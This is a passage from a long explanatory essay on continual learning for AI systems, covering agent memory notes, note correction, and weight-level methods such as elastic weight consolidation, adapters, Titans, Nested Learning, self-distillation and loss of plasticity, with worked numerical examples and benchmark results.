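Bronsdon thinks most products handle the first three steps well enough and that correction is the hard part. Two weeks after he gave his agent a memory, it told him a vendor's approval was still pending, although he had cleared it a week earlier. Lorica's example suggests finding the right note isn't a solved problem either.

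### Four hundred notes and one badge

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) begins with the difficulty that an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will happen next. The article reports a series of experiments with Anthropic's Claude models.

In one of them, models played Pokémon Red, a video game from 1996 in which the player explores a large map and earns badges that mark progress. Each model had a folder where it could read and write notes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a detailed account of the article by a Chinese technology outlet, compares an older and a newer model after about 10,000 steps:

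| | Sonnet 3.7 (older) | Fable 5 (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Note files | 413 | 10 |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 treated everything as potentially useful and wrote a file for every battle, item and character it encountered. These records kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort reading notes instead of playing. At around step 10,000 it began a fourth "master" set of folders. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine, and did not move in the game.

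Fable 5 mostly recorded what the game would not show it again. It saved routes, plans for coming battles and rules it had worked out, but not its position or money, because those were on the screen. One file at the top held its current goals and instructions for using the other notes. Opus 5.5, another recent model, used a similarly small set of notes, kept revising them, and finished the game.

Fable 5 failed seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures in the game to catch, then changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded immediately. It recorded a rule to change the timing after three failures. The rule may be right, but one success is weak evidence, and a note like this can preserve a coincidence.

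The runs are good evidence that a model with frozen weights can carry a project through thousands of steps if it keeps useful notes. They are weaker evidence that better notes caused the better results, because Fable 5 is far more capable than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have got further with the same notes. Giving each model the other's notes would have been a more informative test.

Rigid instructions about what to save can also make memory less useful. Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of its memory on CL-Bench, a database benchmark, when Anthropic told it to record only failures. Anthropic now gives its strongest models simple guidance and leaves the details to them.

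### Correcting notes by "dreaming"

A wrong note can do more harm than a wrong answer, because later sessions may read and trust it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a remedy called dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and stored memories, extracts patterns and tidies the memories. It can also find patterns across several agents' sessions that no single agent would notice. According to Bronsdon, OpenAI and Nous Research have released similar features.

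The name alludes to the role of sleep in the theory of complementary learning systems. The transcripts correspond to the hippocampus and the revised notes to the neocortex. The comparison is limited because dreaming rewrites text without changing the model's weights. 박 (2026) points out in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* that Anthropic's experiments don't show that agents remember the way brains do.

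The Pokémon runs included a good example of the problem. The player has to go through Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark and wrongly noted that it stood on the eastern side of the mountain. So when Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, marked Mt. Moon as done, and walked off the ledge.

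Anthropic then continued the game in two ways. In one, Claude kept the wrong note. It fell back to the earlier road three times, tried to give up, and retreated to a previous city after receiving an automatic message to continue. It never reached the next city. In the other, Anthropic first ran dreaming on the folder. Claude compared the notes with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected note, it went straight back to Mt. Moon and got through.

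This comparison is much better controlled than the one between Sonnet 3.7 and Fable 5, because the starting notes were the same except for the correction. But it covers only one error, which could be found by checking the transcripts. Dreaming would not help when the transcripts contain the same mistake, or when the world has changed since the last session.

People can also repair notes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which session each memory came from, and lets developers return to an earlier version or remove something from the history. Keeping knowledge in text has an advantage here, because nobody can trace, restore or remove an individual fact in a network's weights nearly as easily.

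### A wiki compared with a search tool

Dreaming can also build something new out of old material. Anthropic took about 350,000 internal files, or some 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought. It then had Opus 5 agents write a wiki about them, a set of linked pages that summarised each topic and pointed to further notes. The agents worked through up to 128 sessions, each building on the last. Anthropic tested the result on 25 questions about the files, and 机器之心 gives the share of the grading criteria that the answers met:

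| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki alone, after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki alone, after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Wiki and search, best result | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone was slightly worse than plain search, and it was most useful as a guide to searching. The gain of eight percentage points is modest for such a small test, since it amounts to two more complete answers out of 25. Using the wiki with search also took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question, but building the wiki took tokens too. If each of the 128 sessions had used a million tokens (an assumed figure), Claude would have had to answer 6,400 questions before the wiki reduced total token use.

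The wiki helped more when the answers were spread across documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required information from several documents, Claude met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search alone. When most answers were in a single file, the wiki made no clear difference. In another case, the wiki was supposed to summarise ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes, but Claude produced one of 203 kilobytes.

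In one failure that closely resembled the problem outside text is supposed to avoid, several agents writing contract terms into a shared table overwrote each other's entries. Briefs based on the resulting wiki contained only 41 of 57 required facts (72%). Claude then reviewed the failures and changed the instructions so that a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms exactly. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that coverage rose to 100%. Because Claude revised the instructions after seeing the failures on this task, the perfect score doesn't show how well they would work on new contracts. But the repair required only new instructions and a rebuilt wiki, with no retraining.

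It is unclear whether dreaming is worth the trouble. Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, argues that strong models do just as well when they search their own unedited logs, and that systems should wait to summarise until somebody asks a question, because only then can the agent know which details matter. Kumar was writing on the blog of Hatchery, a company with a product to sell, but the argument is sensible, and search alone did fairly well in Anthropic's test. Searching everything again for each question takes more computation, though, and the agent still needs a way to decide which of two conflicting entries to believe. 杨 reports that Anthropic doesn't expect memory to completely replace searching the original sessions.

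### When old notes become false

A memory that only grows will eventually contain statements that used to be true. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested what happens then. In their simulation an agent repeatedly chose a tool for a task, and notes from earlier tasks told it which tool had worked. In one phase, a hidden change made the old choices wrong. These are the success rates during that phase, averaged over 50 runs:

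| Type of memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Append-only (keeps every note in use) | 0.210 |
| Latest success replaces the previous one | 0.210 |
| Clears the memory after a failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA (withdraws contradicted notes) | 0.950 |

An agent with an append-only memory did about a third worse than one with no memory. Replacing old notes with new ones didn't help either, because the agent saved only its successes. It kept an old note until a different tool succeeded, and following that note stopped it from trying other tools.

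Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when memory does harm. Suppose an agent sees an outdated note in 80% of tasks and follows it half the time. That adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to its failure rate. If its other notes raise its success rate by 0.25, the memory lowers its success rate by 0.15 overall. The memory would help if fewer notes were outdated, or if the agent followed outdated notes less often.

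TEPA counts how often new evidence supports or contradicts each note. It estimates the probability that a note is still valid as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), where s is the number of supporting observations and f the number of contradicting ones. After eight successes the estimate is 0.9, and it would take 21 contradictions to bring it below the cutoff of 0.3. TEPA therefore also checks recent results separately, and withdraws a note when about a third or fewer support it. It keeps withdrawn notes in an archive in case they become true again.

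The figures of 0.21 and 0.31 come from the worst phase, and append-only memory did well while conditions were stable. The test also used fixed rules instead of a language model, which might have detected that the old tool kept failing. When Zhou and colleagues did use a language model, on a test that stated each new fact outright, append-only memory scored 0.583 and keeping only the latest value scored 0.890, the same as TEPA. Replacing an outdated fact is thus easy when the new one is clearly labelled, but much harder when the agent has to infer the change or when the changed fact affects the answer to a question about something else. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored only 0.040.

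In another test, users' preferences changed. A more cautious version of TEPA, which tried out notes before relying on them, avoided the harm from memory, but its overall success rate of 91% was statistically indistinguishable from the rate with no memory.

### Losing an ability without changing a weight

Agents also depend on a harness, which consists of the tools, saved skills and specialist helper agents around the model. In September 2026, Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tested what happens when a harness grows. Its 802 tasks are arranged in 17 sequences that add tools, skills or helpers in stages and never remove any.

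In the first of two settings, the agents carried no experience from one stage to the next and the model's weights stayed fixed, but agents sometimes got worse at tasks they had already solved. The largest loss was a backward transfer of −34.7%, after new helper agents were added. Each type of addition creates its own difficulty. More tools mean more possible actions, a saved skill is useful only if the agent finds and applies it, and helpers require decisions about who should do what.

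Nothing inside the model was lost, and a developer could presumably restore the old performance by hiding the additions, so this isn't forgetting in the strict sense. It resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found, in which a model still had its knowledge but no longer used it.

In the second setting, agents could keep memories, learned skills, revised prompts and code from earlier stages. On workplace tasks with a growing set of tools, one method raised the score to 38.6%, but on the other group of tasks most methods did about as well as an agent that kept nothing, or worse. Methods that best preserved old abilities often made agents worse at using new tools and helpers, and methods that made agents better at using these often harmed old abilities. The stability–plasticity trade-off can therefore appear even when all the learning happens outside the weights.

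### Whether notes can hold a skill

Patel's saxophone example suggests that notes would not be enough even if every note were correct and the agent always found the right one. Notes hold facts and rules, but much of what an experienced worker has learned is a practised ability to notice things and respond to them.

Some skills can be written down without loss. An agent that saves a working program for reconciling two spreadsheets can run it next year without working out the method again. The objection applies to skills that nobody can state as a procedure, such as judging which two minutes of a podcast will interest its listeners. Examples in the prompt can help even with these skills, but they share limited space with everything else in the prompt.

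A more radical argument is that reading notes can't amount to learning at all, at least for a model trained by imitation. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what people write. After six months of studying a subject, a person writes differently because her brain has changed through a huge number of small steps, each building on the last. A frozen network's weights can't change in this way, so to imitate her progress it would have to reproduce the effect of all those steps using only its temporary activity while it reads. The model may learn to write like a student at each stage without acquiring the process that takes a student from one stage to the next.

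In one thought experiment, a language model is trained on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, removed. The model then gets several textbooks on the subject in its prompt. Proponents of the argument predict that it could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or extend the theory. The concepts depend on each other, so a reader who doesn't yet understand matrices can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors. The model has only a fixed number of layers to build up that understanding before it must produce the next token, and it starts over with the same weights for the token after that.

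The model can write notes on what it has worked out, but on this view the notes are just another textbook. A human student who received her own future notes would still need weeks of study to become an expert, because expertise requires a change in the student herself.

The best reply is that writing gives a model more steps. Suppose a subject has 12 concepts, each built on the one before, and the model can work through five in one pass through its layers. After the first pass, it writes an explanation of the fifth. If understanding that explanation takes only one step, the second pass can reach the ninth concept and the third can finish. But if the explanation makes sense only to a reader who has rebuilt the first five concepts, every pass stops at the fifth concept, no matter how many notes the model has written. So the disagreement is about whether a model can explain a new idea in a form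 that it can later understand in very few steps.

There are reasons to think it sometimes can. A model can try many explanations and keep the ones that work. Developers train today's models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and reinforcement learning can reward notes that lead to success later, so the limits of pure imitation don't settle what these models can do. The layers can also reuse the stored results of processing earlier text. Skeptics answer that those results are available only at the same depth or later in the network, so the early layers still have little to draw on when they process a new idea.

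Nobody appears to have run the linear algebra experiment, and success at Pokémon Red is a poor substitute for it. The web has been full of guides to the game for decades, so the models had probably learned most of the important concepts in training and only needed notes on where they were and what to do next. Many jobs may be more like Pokémon than like inventing linear algebra. An experienced accountant who joins a new firm mostly needs to learn its customs, and good notes could cover much of that. The argument matters most for work that requires ideas far from anything in the training data, and even there it is an unproven prediction about what text can convey.

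A developer could also combine the two kinds of learning. The model would work something out in its prompt and write training examples based on it, and the developer would train the weights on those examples. The next session would start with the idea already in the weights. But then the lasting learning would come from gradient descent and not from the notes, and each round of training could again overwrite something the model already knew.

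## The reply from modular memory and protected weights

Training has to change a network's weights, but it doesn't have to change all of them equally. Premise 3, that networks overwrite old learning, describes a design in which one set of weights holds everything and each training step may change any of them. People who give this reply propose changing that design, either by protecting the weights that matter most or by putting new learning in separate or rarely used parts of the model. If that works, overwriting is a fault of the usual method and not of neural networks in general, and premise 4 hardly matters because nobody needs a workaround.

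A separate network for each task would prevent all forgetting, but learning one task could not help with another. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the hard part is sharing what the tasks have in common while preventing interference between them, preferably without marking where one task ends and the next begins.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known way of protecting weights. After a network has learned task A, their method estimates how much each weight matters to A. While the network learns task B, training minimises this loss:

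L = L_B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)², summed over all weights i

L_B is the loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Fᵢ is the weight's importance to A, given by the Fisher information. Near a solution, this measures how sharply the loss on A rises when only that weight changes. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

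The method works perfectly on the two-weight model. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the target 1, and training on it leaves the weights at (1, 0). Moving w₁ harms A and moving w₂ does not, so F₁ = 1 and F₂ = 0. With λ = 1, training on B (input (1, 1), target 0) then minimises:

½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½(w₁ − 1)²

The second term is identical to A's own loss, so the penalty has the same effect as training on both tasks together, although it uses none of A's data. The weights settle at (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

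A small change to the tasks breaks it. Suppose A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, and B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0. Training on A raises both weights equally, to (0.5, 0.5), and both now matter equally, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. Training on B then minimises:

½w₁² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 0.5)² + (λ/2)(w₂ − 0.5)²

These are the results for three strengths of the penalty:

| λ | Weights | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
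|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 9 | (0.45, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The two errors always add up to 0.5, so a stronger penalty only moves the error from the old task to the new one. Yet the weights (0, 1) solve both tasks. Reaching them requires w₂ to rise as w₁ falls, so that their sum stays at 1. The penalty treats each weight separately and resists the rise in w₂, even though that rise would make up for the fall in w₁. Recording how each pair of weights interacts would solve this example, but a network with a billion weights would need a table with 10¹⁸ entries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept only one importance value per weight because calculating it takes little computation.

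Their own tests had good but limited results. One used a series of digit-recognition tasks, each of which scrambled the images' pixels in a different fixed way. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell sharply once the second began. Holding every weight in place equally firmly protected the first task better but kept the network from learning the second properly. When each weight was held according to its importance, the network learned both tasks, and its error rate grew only modestly as more were added. Earlier methods had coped with only two such tasks.

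The other test used ten Atari video games at a time. An agent scored 0 on a game if it played no better than at random and 1 if it reached human level, so the maximum was 10. With ordinary training its total stayed below 1, since it never learned to play more than one game. With elastic weight consolidation it learned several, though it did worse than ten separate networks would have. The agent also had help from a few weights specific to each game, a component that recognised which game it was playing, and replay of stored recent experience from each game.

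Kirkpatrick and colleagues investigated why elastic weight consolidation performed worse than using a separate network for each game. They took an agent trained on one game and perturbed only the weights that their measure rated as irrelevant. This should not have affected the score, but it lowered it about as much as the kind of change that the penalty permits. The measure had underestimated the importance of some weights.

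The method has two further problems in a system that has to learn for years. First, each new task adds more springs, which protect against forgetting but make the network harder to teach. If nine earlier tasks have each attached an equally stiff spring to a weight, and a tenth task pulls on it just as hard, the weight moves only a tenth of the way to where the tenth task needs it. Second, the method has to recalculate importance whenever the task changes, and in a real job the boundaries between tasks are rarely marked. Van de Ven and colleagues describe this reliance on boundaries as a common weakness of methods from this kind of research.

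Newer versions try to measure importance better. Liu and colleagues, who found that important weights overlapped more after a small Llama model was trained on two tasks in a row, trace each of the model's outputs backward through its layers. If a unit's signal of 5 consists of 3 from one connection and 2 from another, 60% of the credit goes back along the first and 40% along the second. Weights that receive a lot of credit on old tasks then get smaller updates. The researchers report less forgetting than with existing methods. But their method also scores weights one at a time, so it would presumably fail on the reversed example above.

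### Adapters on a frozen model

A simpler kind of protection is not to touch the old weights at all. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes the original model and trains a small addition to some of its weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

W is a frozen matrix, and B and A are two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows (a "rank" of 16), B and A together hold only 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many.

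Freezing the base guarantees that the developer can get the original model back by removing the adapter, but the model can still forget while the adapter is on. In the original two-weight example, suppose the developer freezes the weights (1, 0) after task A and adds a separate pair of trainable numbers to them. Training on B sets that pair to (−0.5, −0.5). The sum is (0.5, −0.5), the same weights that ordinary training produced, so the output on A again falls to 0.5. Liu and colleagues' overlapping weights also came from a model trained with adapters.

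If each client has a separate adapter, training for one client can't overwrite what the system learned for another. The system then has to select the right adapter, and training one adapter doesn't improve the others.

An adapter's small size limits both how much a model forgets and how much it learns. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. At the usual low ranks, adapters learned substantially less but kept more of the model's other abilities. Full fine-tuning produced weight changes with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter can represent. This partly supports Transformer's comparison of adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook. Raising the rank lets an adapter learn more but also change more of what the model does.

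### Writing only to rarely used slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues introduced in October 2025, chooses where to store new material by checking which parts of memory the old material uses. It needs a model with a memory layer, a large table of slots that each hold a small set of weights. For each token, the model finds the few slots that best match its current internal signal and uses only those, so most of the table is unused in any given answer.

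When new text arrives, the method counts how often each slot is used and compares this with how widely the slot is used on ordinary pretraining text. It borrows the formula from search engines, which have long given more weight to a word that is frequent in one document but rare elsewhere:

score = (share of the new text's slot uses) × ln((N + 1)/(n + 1))

N is the number of batches of pretraining text in the comparison, and n is the number of those in which the slot was used. Suppose N is 999. A slot that accounts for 5% of uses on the new text but was used in all 999 pretraining batches scores 0.05 × ln(1000/1000) = 0. A slot that accounts for only 1% but was used in 9 pretraining batches scores 0.01 × ln(1000/10), or about 0.046. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots and freezes every other weight. Here it changes the second slot and leaves the first alone, because the first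 probably holds something that many other answers depend on.

Lin and colleagues taught new facts to a model with about 1.3 billion weights and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Each method had learned the new facts equally well:

| Method | Fall in score on old questions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| Low-rank adapter | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

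This is among the clearest evidence for the reply. The same facts went into the model at very different cost to the old ones, so much of the damage depends on which weights training changes. The 71% also shows how little a frozen base protects a model whose adapter must hold many new facts. (Part of all three losses could be the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found.)

The method suits facts better than skills. A fact about one person can be stored in a few slots that nothing else uses, but learning to edit podcasts well probably means changing how the model handles a great deal of ordinary language, and the formula avoids the slots used for ordinary language. An 11% loss at every update would also be far too much.

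### A memory that learns while it reads

The methods so far change when training happens or which weights it updates. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), a design from Google Research, instead adds a component whose weights keep changing as the model reads. An attention mechanism with a limited window handles recent text, and the added component, a small neural network, stores what has left the window.

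The memory network learns to link "keys" to "values", which are two numerical descriptions of each token. When a token arrives, the network predicts the value from the key. The error measures how surprising the token is, and a more surprising token causes a larger update:

M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t

S_t = η × S_{t−1} − θ × (gradient of the error on token t)

M is the memory network's weights, and θ scales the effect of the current surprise. Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0, the correct value is 1, and the error is the squared difference. With θ = 0.25 and η = 0, the memory moves to 0.5 the first time the item is presented, 0.75 the second and 0.875 the third. The surprise is smaller each time, so the memory changes less.

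The other term, with η, carries some surprise forward, which keeps the updates large enough to store important but unremarkable details that may follow a dramatic sentence. The model adjusts η and θ to each input, so it can drop the old surprise when the subject changes. The model also gradually erases old contents, because a small network processing millions of tokens would otherwise run out of room.

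Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans outperformed standard Transformers with the same attention window, roughly matched Transformers that could attend to the whole text, and could search texts of more than 2 million tokens. Their largest model had 760 million weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the design, found the results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

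Titans changes its weights after deployment, as critics of frozen models have asked, but the changes usually don't last. *ATLAS* (2025), a later design of the same kind, notes that once the memory is cleared, typically no learning or skill carries over to a new, independent context. It therefore prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training". By that description, a system like Titans handles very long documents better, but it would still lose what it had learned about Patel's podcast when the session ended. A company could save the memory instead of clearing it, but the gradual erasure would continue, and nobody has shown that useful skills would survive it.

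### Fast and slow layers

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) adds components that change more slowly. It describes an ordinary language model as a system with only two speeds. Attention responds to every token and loses everything when the context ends, while the layers that store knowledge from pretraining never change. The paper proposes instead a chain of blocks, each updating at its own rate.

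Suppose three blocks update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps respectively. Each block adds up the corrections from everything it processes between updates, then applies them together. The fast block adapts quickly but soon loses what it learned. The slow block responds mostly to persistent patterns, because a single correction has little effect on a total over 10,000 steps. If the fast block overwrites something that a slower one still holds, the model can partly recover it.

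Their model, HOPE, combines this chain with a version of Titans that also learns how to update itself. In one test, models learned categories of text a few at a time and then had to sort examples into all of them. The texts were requests to a digital assistant, questions from bank customers, and encyclopedia entries. HOPE was more accurate on all three than in-context learning and the other continual-learning methods tested.

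Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) wrote in Google's *Introducing Nested Learning* that the approach was meant to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. Bing Liu thought it probably made a model forget only a little less. He told Transformer that the idea was not new and that he did not consider it a breakthrough. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz how far the results went toward full continual learning, he replied that what he had explained might be enough, "but I doubt that".

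The tests don't settle the matter. According to Transformer, they did not examine whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real-world settings, and they used models with 760 million to 1.3 billion weights. The robotics researcher Chris Paxton thought HOPE seemed "far from use on anything more than toy tasks".

Behrouz accepts a more basic limit in his later work. Updating blocks at different speeds makes interference rarer, but the slow block still updates eventually and can then overwrite what it held. At some steps, all the blocks update together. The chain also has a fixed number of weights, so as it stores more, it can postpone forgetting but not prevent it.

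### Learning from a better-informed copy

In 2026, several groups developed a more direct form of self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs. Two copies of the model with the same weights act as teacher and student, but only the teacher's prompt includes something useful, such as a worked example. The student generates an answer. The teacher then calculates how likely it would have been to generate each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

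Suppose a firm wants its assistant to offer an exchange before a refund. The teacher, a copy of the model with an example of this in its prompt, gives "exchange" a probability of 0.9. The student, a copy without the example, gives it 0.3, and training raises that probability. Where the example makes no difference, the two copies already agree, so training changes almost nothing. Training on an ordinary example answer would also have pushed the model toward the writer's wording.

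This carries what a model can do in one session over to every session, which in-context learning does not do. SDFT, a method from Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, uses this technique to learn from demonstrations and forgets less than standard supervised fine-tuning. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes another system that repeatedly extracts lessons from a deployed model's interactions and trains them into the weights in this way.

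The student can learn only what the teacher can already do with the extra information in its context. If a model can't solve a problem even after reading a textbook, as some people predict for linear algebra, then the copy given the textbook can't teach the student to solve it.

The method can also do harm. Behrouz and colleagues cite a study of mathematical reasoning by Jeonghye Kim and colleagues, in which the teacher was given detailed information about the solution. With that information, the teacher expressed little doubt, and the student learned to do the same. The student improved quickly on problems like those in its training, but its performance on different kinds of problems fell by up to 40%. Other groups have reported that training collapses when developers simply repeat the process many times. This is a serious problem for continual learning, which requires such repetition.

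### Google's "sleep" phase

Behrouz and colleagues think repeated self-distillation goes wrong partly because the model has no room for what it learns. Their proposal builds on HOPE's chain of fast and slow blocks and adds periods of "sleep", during which the model receives little or no outside data. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the proposal as a way for language models to learn new facts continually. A version of the paper had been public since September 2025.

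Sleep has two stages. The consolidation stage begins when a fast block is due for an update that could overwrite what it holds:

1. The training program calculates the update but does not apply it yet.
2. It adds a small new group of weights, called an expert, to the next slower block, and freezes everything else.
3. The old version of the model generates text. The program trains the new expert until the updated model behaves like the old one, even though the fast block has changed.
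4. It applies the update and clears the temporary experts in the fast block, which frees that space for new learning.

The training in step 3 combines self-distillation with a reward for continuing the old model's text the way the old model did. Part of the reward depends on how similar the two continuations are in meaning, and part on how many edits would turn one into the other. A ten-token continuation that needs two edits earns 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 for the edit part.

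Only the new expert trains, so the older contents of the slow block don't change. But new experts take up space. Each block can clear its experts after passing their contents to a slower one, except the slowest block, which must keep growing or eventually run out of room. In practice, Behrouz and colleagues suggest building the spare weights into the model from the start and switching them on as needed, which sets a limit in advance.

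In the second stage, called dreaming, the model generates practice material about what it has recently learned, sometimes activating an unrelated expert at random to encourage new combinations. The program trains a temporary copy of the model on each selected "dream" and rewards the dreams that improve the copy's score on a task. This process changes the model's weights, unlike Anthropic's process of the same name, which tidies an agent's notes. It extends SEAL, an MIT method that, according to MIT News, lets a model write its own training data from new input and then determine the best way to learn from it. Dreaming needs no human-written examples, but it does need a task with a score, and much of what an employee learns isn't scored.

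In the most direct test of forgetting, models learned to translate two languages that had not been in their pretraining, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that had only the text in its prompt lost most of its gains when it had to handle both. HOPE kept more with each added level of consolidation, and with three levels it did nearly as well as when it learned either language alone. A model trained with supervised fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages so badly that it did worse on it than the ordinary model. This is a good result for HOPE, but the test used a sequence of only two languages.

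A different experiment measured whether a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages alone | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, with four levels of memory | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

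Dreaming accounts for 13.2 of the 17 points that sleep gained on single passages, and for 10 of the 14.3 points on 200 passages. Most of the benefit therefore came from better study material, which helps a model learn. The figures do not measure what the model lost elsewhere. Plain fine-tuning on 200 passages achieved almost nothing, which shows that a model can fail to learn something in the first place as well as forget it later.

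The case for adding weights is weaker than the case for dreaming. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, consolidation raised the score of Qwen3 8B from 73.8% to 79.2%, and a simpler form of self-distillation raised it to 76.6%. Consolidation without the added weights still reached 78.2%. A one-point difference is very small on a test of this size, and reasoning scores don't directly measure forgetting. Testing the claim that forgetting comes from a lack of capacity would require running a long sequence of tasks with and without the added weights.

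On a set of visual puzzles, sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%. The test set had only eight puzzles, chosen after removing ones the model could not solve under standard settings. If each method made five attempts per puzzle, the difference would be three successes out of 40.

### Networks that stop learning

All of these methods try to preserve what a network has already learned, but a network that learns for years must also remain able to learn new things. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues tested this ability in a 2024 Nature paper. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell a new pair of object types apart, and the researchers measured only how well the network learned the current pair.

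With standard training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves. The network had become worse at learning tasks that were no harder than before. Many of its hidden units had stopped responding to any input, and its weights had grown large.

A second experiment added new classes of picture five at a time until there were 100, and the network always trained on all the classes so far, so forgetting was not the problem. The network still ended up about 5 percentage points less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes. This counts against the idea that replay alone can keep a model learning indefinitely, since the network had all the old data and not just 1% of it.

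Their remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training with one extra step. The program keeps a running estimate of how useful each hidden unit is:

usefulness = average size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

A unit with an average output of 2 and outgoing weights that total 0.5 scores 1, while one with an average output of 0.1 and outgoing weights that total 1 scores 0.1. Periodically, the program resets one of the lowest-scoring units. It gives the unit random incoming weights, like those in a new network, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the reset doesn't change the current output. The program doesn't reset new units for a while, because they need time to become useful. At a rate of one in 100,000 units per step, a layer of 2,000 units would have one unit reset every 50 steps.

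With this change, the network went on learning new pairs of objects well over thousands of tasks. This fixes a different problem from forgetting, and it may make forgetting worse. The usefulness score depends on recent data, so a unit that was essential for an old task but has been inactive since then scores low and is among the first to be replaced. Elastic weight consolidation would protect that unit's weights. A system that needs both lasting memory and lasting plasticity has to distinguish useless units from inactive ones that may be needed again, and neither method can do that.

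It is also uncertain how much this problem affects language models, since developers usually stop training them long before anything like a 2,000th task. The problem would matter more for a model that never stopped training.

### Tests on large models

None of these experiments used a model close to the frontier. Kirkpatrick's and Dohare's networks were tiny by current standards. The sleep experiments used existing models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Transformer gives an estimate of a trillion weights for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 770 times as many as the largest HOPE model has.

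A larger model probably has more spare capacity, so it should be easier to add new learning without overwriting the old. But protecting a larger model also takes more memory. Elastic weight consolidation stores each weight's current value, old value and importance, so a trillion weights at two bytes per number take 6 terabytes instead of 2. Designs like Titans and HOPE also change the model's basic structure. Nested Learning describes a way to start from an existing model's weights, which would avoid some of the cost of training a new one, but a company would still have to test whether a design that outperforms others at 1 billion weights still does at a trillion, since many promising designs have not.

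Adapters are the most widely used of these methods commercially. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train them for Gemini models, and Transformer considers it likely that OpenAI and Anthropic use similar tools. Developers can therefore add learned weights to very large models without altering the original weights. Customers mostly train a model for one purpose and then stop, which is much easier than teaching it new things every week.

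## Tests of whether AI agents improve with practice

An AI system can keep what it learns in notes, in a library of programs or in its weights. Keeping it answers Patel's complaint only if the system then gets better at its work. In 2026 several groups built tests for such improvement, mostly on agents whose weights stay fixed and whose notes carry over between tasks.

### Why a high score is not learning

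Most benchmarks carry nothing over from one task to the next, so the total score measures what a model can do from a fresh start. A score that rises over a series of tasks doesn't prove that the model learned, because the later tasks may have been easier.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran every system twice on the same tasks. In one run the system kept its memory from task to task, and in the other they wiped it before each task. The difference is the gain:

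gain = score with memory − score without memory

Whatever makes a task easy or hard for a particular system affects both scores, so the gain isolates what experience added.

In one test, an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database and may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question. Its score is the share of the 15 it doesn't use. Suppose it needs 9 queries with its memory wiped, for a score of 6/15 = 0.4, and 3 queries with its memory intact, for a score of 12/15 = 0.8. Its gain is the difference between the two scores, 0.4. A stronger agent that needs 2 queries either way scores 0.87 and has a gain of zero.

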